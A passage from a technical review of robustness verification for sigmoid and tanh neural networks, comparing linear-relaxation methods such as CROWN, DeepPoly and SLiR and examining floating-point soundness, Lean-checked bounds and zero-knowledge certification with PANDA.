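| Activation | Networks | Checks | Baseline verified | Tuned search verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
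| Sigmoid | two for CIFAR-10, one for MNIST | 1,200 | 235 | 242 |
| Tanh | one for CIFAR-10 | 400 | 17 | 18 |

The paper reports that the output bound improves by 25% on average, but it divides each change by the new bound. Its largest improvement, from −15.611 to −5.506, counts as 184% this way, although the bound moved only 65% of the way to 0. Dividing by the old bounds gives an average of about 15%. The paper gives no running times, but 150 trials require 150 complete bound computations per image.

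The tuned tangent points cluster around one value in each layer of the convolutional sigmoid network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.0313, where the average bound improved most. A statistical test confirms that their distribution differs from CROWN's, and the paper interprets the cluster as a hint that an optimal region exists. However, the method itself produces clusters, because all neurons start at the same point and those whose first line is sound stay there. Gradient descent with a separate variable for each neuron would be a fairer test of whether the best tangent points coincide.

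### SLiR: optimise the slope and recompute the intercept

Kern and colleagues built their verifier, SLiR, on exact shifting and restrict each slope to the useful range given by the curve's convex hull. SLiR does not clamp the slope to this range. It optimises an unrestricted variable θ and converts it to a slope m:

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)σ(θ).

The sigmoid here keeps m between its limits and is unrelated to the network's activation. It also adapts the step to the width of the range, which differs between neurons. A drawback is that the slope can approach a limit but never reach it, and θ has less effect as the slope gets closer. In the two-neuron network, the best lower line has exactly the largest permitted slope, which a clamp reaches but SLiR only approaches.

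To convert a starting slope to θ, let r be its position within the range, from 0 to 1. The correct formula is θ = log(r/(1 − r)), but the paper prints log(r). With the printed formula, the lines would remain sound, but the optimisation would start from the wrong slope. For example, a slope meant to start in the middle of the range would start a third of the way up.

SLiR first runs 100 gradient steps to find lines with a small relaxation area, and then 20 steps on the output bounds in each direction. Kern and colleagues compared it with α-CROWN on two existing MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, at ε = 8/255 and on the same 100 images:

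| Method | Sigmoid verified | Time | Tanh verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, starting lines | 27 | 16 s | 10 | 19 s |
| SLiR, starting lines | 29 | 205 s | 16 | 201 s |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 33 | 3,185 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, optimised | 33 | 4,966 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

After optimisation, SLiR and α-CROWN are practically equal, but SLiR takes 56% longer on sigmoid and 38% longer on tanh. SLiR's advantage is in its starting lines, which enclose an area of 4.54 in a tanh example from the paper's appendix, compared with 7.48 for α-CROWN's. That example must use a wider interval than the running example, where the smallest possible area is 1.11.

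The headline figure of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches the MNIST result for LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x), which is not S-shaped. The figure does not apply to sigmoid or tanh. On LiSHT, SLiR verified 86 images, compared with 11 for a method that precomputes lines from examples and 9 for α-CROWN. On Mish, which is also not S-shaped, SLiR verified 66 images, compared with 28 and 6. The difference was smaller for GeLU, at 75 to 70, where α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation.

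The tests also include another S-shaped activation, LogLog, defined as 1 − exp(−exp(x)). Its inflection point is at 0, but it lacks the symmetry of tanh. On the MNIST network, optimisation raised the number of verified images from 23 to 32, while the best earlier method verified 24 and α-CROWN failed with a numerical error. The restrictions on the slope mattered here, as widening the slope range reduced the count to 25, and optimising the slope directly instead of θ reduced it to 24.

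*Fastened CROWN* argues that a larger search space should give even tighter bounds, since a line that is looser at one neuron can occasionally tighten the bounds at the output. In the LogLog result, however, the optimiser takes only a few gradient steps and does better in a smaller space that contains only tight lines.

SLiR's other advantage is simplicity. Its relaxations for the activations that both tools support take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

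### What competition winners use

α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised lines with splitting, won VNN-COMP again in 2025, as Kern and colleagues list. According to Verified-Intelligence, it ranked first in every scored benchmark that year. In the 2026 competition, even the minimal entrant SuperSimple used optimised CROWN bounds.

The competition scores cover whole verifiers on many kinds of network, most of them without sigmoid or tanh. They show that the strongest tools use optimised lines, but they don't measure how much tangent-point optimisation contributes.

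### Is the optimisation worth its cost?

In the comparison by Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN's 40 gradient steps of optimisation took almost 200 times as long as computing its starting bounds. Each step therefore took about as long as five plain bound computations, because the verifier has to differentiate through the computation as well as run it. The extra time was roughly 530 seconds for each additional sigmoid image and 360 seconds for each additional tanh image, on four processor cores.

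Better starting lines improve verification with less computation. They alone raised the number of verified tanh images from 10 to 16, a gain more than half as large as the one α-CROWN got by optimising. SLiR took 200 seconds to find these lines because it searches for small areas by gradient descent. For sigmoid and tanh, VeriNet's rule gives the lines of smallest area directly, so most of that search looks unnecessary.

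The possible gain also depends on the width of the intervals. On [−0.1, 0.1], the slope of a useful upper line for tanh can vary only between 0.990 and 0.998, so the choice hardly matters. Similarly, on convolutional sigmoid networks, the improvement from the tuned search with shared settings vanished at the smallest perturbations. With wide intervals, the bounds can be too loose for any choice of lines to verify an image. On the fully connected sigmoid network for CIFAR-10, the tuned search improved the average bound by about 10% at each of the three largest perturbations but still verified no images.

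A verifier can avoid much of the computation by optimising the lines only when the starting ones fail to prove the property, and by stopping as soon as the bound proves it. In the two-neuron network, one optimisation step is enough.

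## Rounding errors, saturation and machine-checked bounds

CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly choose lines that touch the curve, which leaves no margin for error at the point of contact. A computer has to round each line's slope and intercept, which can push the line across the curve.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. The spacing doubles between 1 and 2 and halves between 0.25 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest number, which may be above or below the exact value.

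The upper line of slope 0.5 for tanh on [−1, 2] has the exact intercept 0.2664199877. The nearest 32-bit number is 0.2664199769, so the rounded line is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ below the curve near z = 0.881. The lower line's intercept also rounds towards 0, and that line cuts the curve too. These errors lower the bound on d in the two-neuron network by 2 × 10⁻⁸. The proof remains correct because the bound was already well above the true maximum. An error this small can cause a false proof only if there is almost no other slack, but some calculations magnify rounding errors.

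### Nearly equal endpoints

The chord's slope is the difference between two curve values divided by the interval's width. Correct rounding of two values between 0.5 and 1 can change their difference by up to 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, so the slope can be wrong by up to 6.0 × 10⁻⁸/(u − l). The error can reach 0.00006 for an interval of width 0.001, and 0.5 for two neighbouring inputs just above 1.

When l = 1 and u is the next 32-bit floating-point number, 1.00000012, the chord's true slope is 0.42. But tanh(l) and tanh(u) both round to 0.76159418, so the computed slope is 0 and the chord becomes a flat line at that height. This line is 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ above the curve at l and 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ below it at u, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

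CROWN's slope test does not detect the error. The curve's slope is about 0.42 at both ends, which exceeds the computed chord slope of 0, so the test accepts the chord as both an upper and a lower line. In exact arithmetic, the curve's slope cannot exceed the chord's at both ends.

If l = u, the chord's slope is 0/0, which floating-point arithmetic evaluates to NaN ("not a number"). Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false. If the final bound is NaN, a program that reports "robust" only when the bound is at most 0 will therefore report "unknown", but one that reports "unknown" only when the bound is above 0 will report "robust".

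### Saturated neurons

A neuron is saturated when its input is so far from zero that changing the input hardly changes the output. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 for x above about 9.01, and the sigmoid σ(x) does so for x above about 17.33. The slope formulas 1 − tanh²(x) and σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) then give 0, although the true slope is positive.

On the interval [9.5, 12], tanh rounds to 1 at both ends. CROWN's lower line is the chord between the endpoints, so it becomes the horizontal line at height 1. Since tanh is always less than 1, this line lies above the curve on the whole interval and is not a valid lower bound. The error is largest at the left end, where it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

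CROWN's form α(y + β) causes a second problem. When α = 0, dividing the intercept by α to get β gives infinity, and multiplying that by 0 gives NaN. Zhang and colleagues recommend computing the intercept directly, which gives 1 here. This avoids the NaN, but the lower line is still above the curve.

At slope 0, the equal-slope formulas also produce NaN, because they multiply the slope by artanh √(1 − m), which is infinite. A program that uses exact shifting therefore has to treat a flat line separately and compare it only with the ends of the interval.

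Slopes also lose accuracy before they reach 0. At x = 8, the computed value of 1 − tanh²(x) is 4.77 × 10⁻⁷, which is 6% too high. This matters for DeepPoly, whose lines tolerate a slope that is too small but not one that is too large. The equivalent formula

tanh′(x) = 4e^(−2|x|)/(1 + e^(−2|x|))²

avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. For the sigmoid, a program can compute s = σ(−|x|) and then s(1 − s), which is accurate for the same reason.

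### Errors inside exp and tanh

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correctly rounded results for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. It recommends but does not require them for functions such as exp and tanh, so a library's exp or tanh can have a larger error than correct rounding allows.

The correctly rounded single-precision value of tanh(2) is 0.96402758, and the next single-precision number below it is 0.96402752. A library whose error stays below the gap between adjacent numbers may return either. DeepPoly's upper line on [−1, 2] passes through the computed right end of the curve, so if the library returns the lower value, the line passes 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ below tanh(2) there.

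Evaluating tanh directly from its definition causes larger errors. At x = 0.0001, the formula (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) gives 0.0001000166 in 32-bit arithmetic, which is too large because tanh(x) is slightly less than x for small positive x. For x above about 88.7, e^x exceeds the largest 32-bit number and the result is NaN.

The verifier needs a proven limit on the error in the library's tanh and has to widen each tanh value by that amount before using it. Rounding the later steps in a safe direction does not correct this error.

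### Interval coefficients and outward rounding

DeepZ and DeepPoly replace each uncertain number with an interval that contains its exact value. They round the lower end towards −∞ and the upper end towards +∞ (outward rounding).

In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues apply this to the slope λ, the centre μ₁ and the half-width μ₂ of the activation's form. They also add an error allowance because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms.

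DeepPoly gives every coefficient of its lines an interval in the same way. On the narrow interval starting at 1, the calculation has four steps:

1. Rounding down and up places tanh(l) in [0.76159412, 0.76159418] and tanh(u) in [0.76159418, 0.76159424].
2. Subtracting the intervals places the rise of the curve between 0 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Dividing by the width, also 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, places the chord's slope in [0, 1].
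4. For a lower line, the verifier uses the smallest value that these coefficients allow, and for an upper line the largest.

The true slope, 0.42, is inside the computed interval, whereas ordinary rounding gave 0 with no indication of the error.

Interval coefficients also complicate backward substitution. The sign of a coefficient determines whether the verifier inserts the upper or the lower line, and an interval that spans zero leaves the sign uncertain. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the whole term with a constant. Suppose a neuron's output lies in [−0.762, 0.964] and its coefficient in [−10⁻⁸, 2 × 10⁻⁸]. For a lower bound, the constant is the smallest possible product, about −1.5 × 10⁻⁸. This is one use of the output interval that DeepPoly stores with each pair of lines.

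### Returning to a box or shifting the line

Even with these precautions, a chord that starts at one end of the interval can cross the curve before it reaches the other end. Singh and colleagues report that this happens often for small perturbations. When DeepPoly detects a crossing, it uses two flat lines instead, giving the box [φ(l), φ(u)] with the lower value rounded down and the upper one rounded up.

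On the narrow interval starting at 1, the box is [0.76159412, 0.76159424]. It is only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ high, so the flat lines lose almost no precision. For the saturated interval [9.5, 12], the box is [0.99999994, 1], which is sound and also narrow. A box is much looser on a wide interval. For tanh on [−2, −0.5], it would raise DeepPoly's relaxation area from 0.297 to 0.753.

A verifier can allow for rounding errors by raising the intercept of each upper line and lowering that of each lower line by a margin larger than the possible error. This loosens the bounds only slightly. For example, raising the chord on [−2, −0.5] by a millionth adds 0.0000015 to the area between the upper and lower lines.

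Exact shifting makes it easier to choose the margin. It works for any slope, even a poor approximation of the chord's, so the margin only has to cover errors in the intercept. For tanh on [−1, 2] with a slope between 0 and 1, they come from three steps:

- The value of tanh contributes at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ if the library's error is below one spacing.
- The product of slope and input is at most 2 in size, so rounding it adds at most 6 × 10⁻⁸.
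- The final subtraction has a result below 4 in size, so rounding it adds at most 12 × 10⁻⁸.

The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a shift of 10⁻⁶ is more than enough for the comparisons at the ends. An error in the computed equal-slope point adds very little, because the gap between the line and the curve has zero derivative there. If the point is off by 10⁻⁴, the intercept changes by less than 4 × 10⁻⁹.

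A safety shift covers rounding errors in the line but not in the matrix products of backward substitution. For a sum of 1,024 products in 32-bit floating point, the standard error bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the products' absolute values. This bound can be far larger than the shift. To make the whole proof sound, the verifier must also account for these errors.

### Which GPU verifiers account for rounding

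GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors (GPUs), accounts for its own rounding errors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes both GPUPoly and DeepPoly as sound under floating-point arithmetic. It contrasts them with CR-IBP, a GPU method that combines CROWN with interval bounds and can give incorrect results because of rounding.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares a new certifier with ERAN, the toolset that includes GPUPoly. Murray knows of no other public verifier that is sound under floating-point arithmetic and has run on networks of the size tested. By that account, auto_LiRPA and the α,β-CROWN verifier built on it rely on ordinary floating point.

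In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) group CROWN and α-CROWN with DeepZ and DeepPoly as methods that handle rounding and correctly bound the exact network. The CROWN paper does not support this, since its theorems use real numbers and its rules give each slope and intercept as a single value with no rounding direction. Zhong and colleagues also state that CROWN's correctness assumes real-number arithmetic. It is safer to assume that a CROWN-based tool does not use outward rounding unless its documentation says it does.

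Newer systems concentrate on speed. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe Scepter, which generates a specialised GPU program for each network architecture. It ran DeepPoly on a network with 13.6 million neurons and was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. They prove that the generated program computes the same bounds as the general one in exact arithmetic, but the proof does not cover rounding differences between the two.

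Outward rounding can also prevent a verifier from finding many proofs. Murray ran GPUPoly in 32-bit arithmetic on five image classifiers with ReLU activations, and it certified almost nothing on four of them. Even when Murray modified GPUPoly to allow for less rounding error than it should, on three of the models it failed to certify most of what it could certify in exact arithmetic. The test did not include sigmoid or tanh networks, but they accumulate rounding errors in the same matrix products.

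An option that takes less work is to repeat close decisions in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. This makes a false proof much less likely but does not rule it out.

### The network rounds too

All of these measures help ensure that the verified statement is true of the exact network, which computes every sum and tanh without rounding. The network that people run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its outputs differ from the exact ones.

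Saturation can make a bound that is sound in exact arithmetic unsound in floating point. On [9.5, 12], the exact tanh never exceeds tanh(12), which is 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1, so a flat upper line at that height is sound for the exact network. In a 32-bit network, tanh evaluates to exactly 1 on this interval, so the line lies below every computed value. The box [0.99999994, 1] contains the tanh outputs of both networks.

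Szász and colleagues show that rounding error depends on the order of operations as well as the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. Parallel hardware can add the same terms in a different order from one run to the next. They built networks that detect these properties of the computing environment and change their behaviour in a chosen environment. All the verifiers they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

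Murray measured how much rounding matters in networks that have not been sabotaged. Murray started with an existing certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates existed only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

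The result changed when Murray added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this left the network almost unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a nearby image that the 32-bit network classified differently. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

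This alteration relies on ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. The same bias on a tanh neuron would saturate it and destroy the signal. Tanh networks may still be vulnerable, because large cancelling terms can also arise in their weighted sums. Murray's certifier bounds the network's rounding error separately, but it requires activations that floating-point arithmetic computes exactly, which excludes sigmoid and tanh.

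### What LeanCert and TorchLean prove

A program can contain mistakes even if its formulas are correct. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, lets developers prove statements about the functions that a verifier uses. Two Lean projects cover sigmoid or tanh, but neither yet includes a proof that the sloped lines of DeepPoly or CROWN are valid bounds.

LeanCert's *Verified DeepPoly Sigmoid Relaxation* proves that σ(l) ≤ σ(x) ≤ σ(u) for every x in [l, u]. These bounds are the flat lines that were too loose for the two-neuron network, although the name DeepPoly suggests sloped ones.

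LeanCert also supplies fractions that are provably below or above the true value of the sigmoid. A checker can use them to compute sound flat bounds without relying on a library's exp function. LeanCert proves that the chord passes through both endpoints, but not that it bounds the curve. The module reserves the chord for tighter bounds in future and contains no tangent lines.

Extending LeanCert's proofs to cover DeepPoly's lines looks like little extra work. LeanCert already proves that the sigmoid is increasing and that its slope is s(1 − s), where s = σ(x). As x increases from l to u, s increases from σ(l) to σ(u), and because s(1 − s) is concave in s, the slope is smallest at l or u. DeepPoly's soundness proof relies on this fact, and the rest of the proof compares slopes.

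*TorchLean* (2026) covers more of the verification process. It includes interval propagation with a soundness proof, a basic forward pass with linear bounds, and a backward pass for a chosen output quantity. Its developers are still working on a Lean version of the full α,β-CROWN procedure, with optimised lines and splitting.

For sigmoid and tanh, the executable code in TorchLean's *Runtime CROWN operators* evaluates the function at both ends of the interval and uses the smaller and larger results as bounds. It uses sloped lines only for ReLU, so the bounds lose their linear dependence on the input at every sigmoid or tanh layer that these operators handle.

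TorchLean keeps this code separate from the proof modules, although the proofs can refer to its functions. The functions accept different number types. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the result depends on the library's tanh, and a theorem about real numbers does not cover the error in that implementation.

The four-point lemma reduces the soundness of a line to a few comparisons, so unverified code could find the slope and intercept, and a small verified program could then make those comparisons.

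### How PANDA checks hidden lines

PANDA, the system from *Certified but Private*, applies this division of work to networks whose weights are secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a model's owner convince an outsider that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, which here are the weights, intervals and lines.

The owner first runs CROWN with integers and commits to all the numbers. A commitment hides a number but prevents the owner from changing it later. For each upper line, the proof then has these steps:

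1. The owner commits to l, u, the slope, the intercept and the two equal-slope points p and q.
2. A lookup proof shows that the claimed values of σ at l, u, p and q appear in a public table.
3. A second table, for σ′, confirms the curve's slopes at p and q, and an arithmetic proof shows that both equal the line's slope.
4. Further proofs show that p ≤ 0 ≤ q and that the line satisfies the version of the lemma without cases.

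The same steps, mirrored, apply to lower lines. Separate proofs cover the final comparison and the matrix products in backward substitution. The proof does not cover the search for tangent points, because a wrong result would fail the checks.

The table for σ′ takes memory, and Zhong and colleagues show how to avoid it. On the convex side, they look for a table point z₀ where the line's slope lies between

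(σ(z₀) − σ(z₀ − δ))/δ and (σ(z₀ + δ) − σ(z₀))/δ.

An equal-slope point must then lie within δ of z₀. On the concave side the inequalities reverse. The method is guaranteed to find such a point only if the curve's slope keeps rising, or keeps falling, everywhere within 2δ of the point, so it can fail near 0. If δ is too small, the computed slopes become unreliable for the same reason as the slope of a chord between nearly equal endpoints. If the table stores values between −1 and 1 with 14 bits, they are 0.00012 apart, and with δ = 0.01 the computed slopes change in steps of 0.012.

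### What quantisation does to the guarantee

Zero-knowledge proofs work with integers, so PANDA multiplies each real number by a scaling factor and rounds it, a step called quantisation. Its main experiments use 14 bits per number. Zhong and colleagues measure the resulting error as drift, the percentage difference between PANDA's output bounds and CROWN's. These are the results for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, on one processor core:

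| Layers and activation | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sigmoid | 75 s | 3.3 s | 9 MB | 0.62% |
| 2, tanh | 83 s | 3.6 s | 9 MB | 0.39% |
| 3, sigmoid | 172 s | 7.8 s | 19 MB | 1.66% |
| 3, tanh | 179 s | 7.8 s | 20 MB | 1.83% |
| 4, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | −0.01% |
| 4, sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 2.48% |
| 4, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 6.33% |

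Proving a result for a four-layer sigmoid or tanh network takes about 700 times as long as running CROWN. For the three-layer networks, table lookups and range checks account for about three quarters of the proving time. Drift grows with depth with both activations and is much larger than with ReLU.

A percentage is not very informative for images whose bound is close to 0, where a small absolute error can change the verification result. The choice of test images also limits the evidence. Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on properties that CROWN had already proved, and PANDA proved all of them, so quantisation lost no proofs in the test. Checking whether it creates false proofs would require testing properties that CROWN fails to prove, especially some that an attack has shown to be false.

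PANDA can produce false proofs because it rounds down, not outward, whenever it changes a scaling factor. It also proves that it rounded down correctly. Rounding down is safe for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too low. The tanh values in a 14-bit table covering −1 to 1 can also be off by 0.00006, about a thousand times the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 1.

PANDA proves that the quantised numbers satisfy its constraints. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this makes the quantised network robust, and that they give no guarantee for the original floating-point network. The code they tested also uses simpler, non-zero-knowledge versions of the cryptographic protocols, so it cannot yet keep a company's weights secret. They expect the full versions to increase proving time by a small constant factor.

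Azkaban, another zero-knowledge system from 2026, does provide a proof that quantisation preserves soundness. According to Zhong and colleagues, it builds on DeepZ instead of CROWN and tracks rounding error using interval analysis with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. PANDA's proofs are faster to produce and much smaller.

DeepZ's lines are easy to make sound under rounding. A slope that rounds down is still sound, and the half-width μ₂ can absorb the error in the other constants. However, the relaxation is much looser on intervals such as [−1, 2]. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's interval analysis to PANDA. CROWN's tangents and chords would then need intercepts rounded outward, because an error in either direction can make one of these lines cross the curve.
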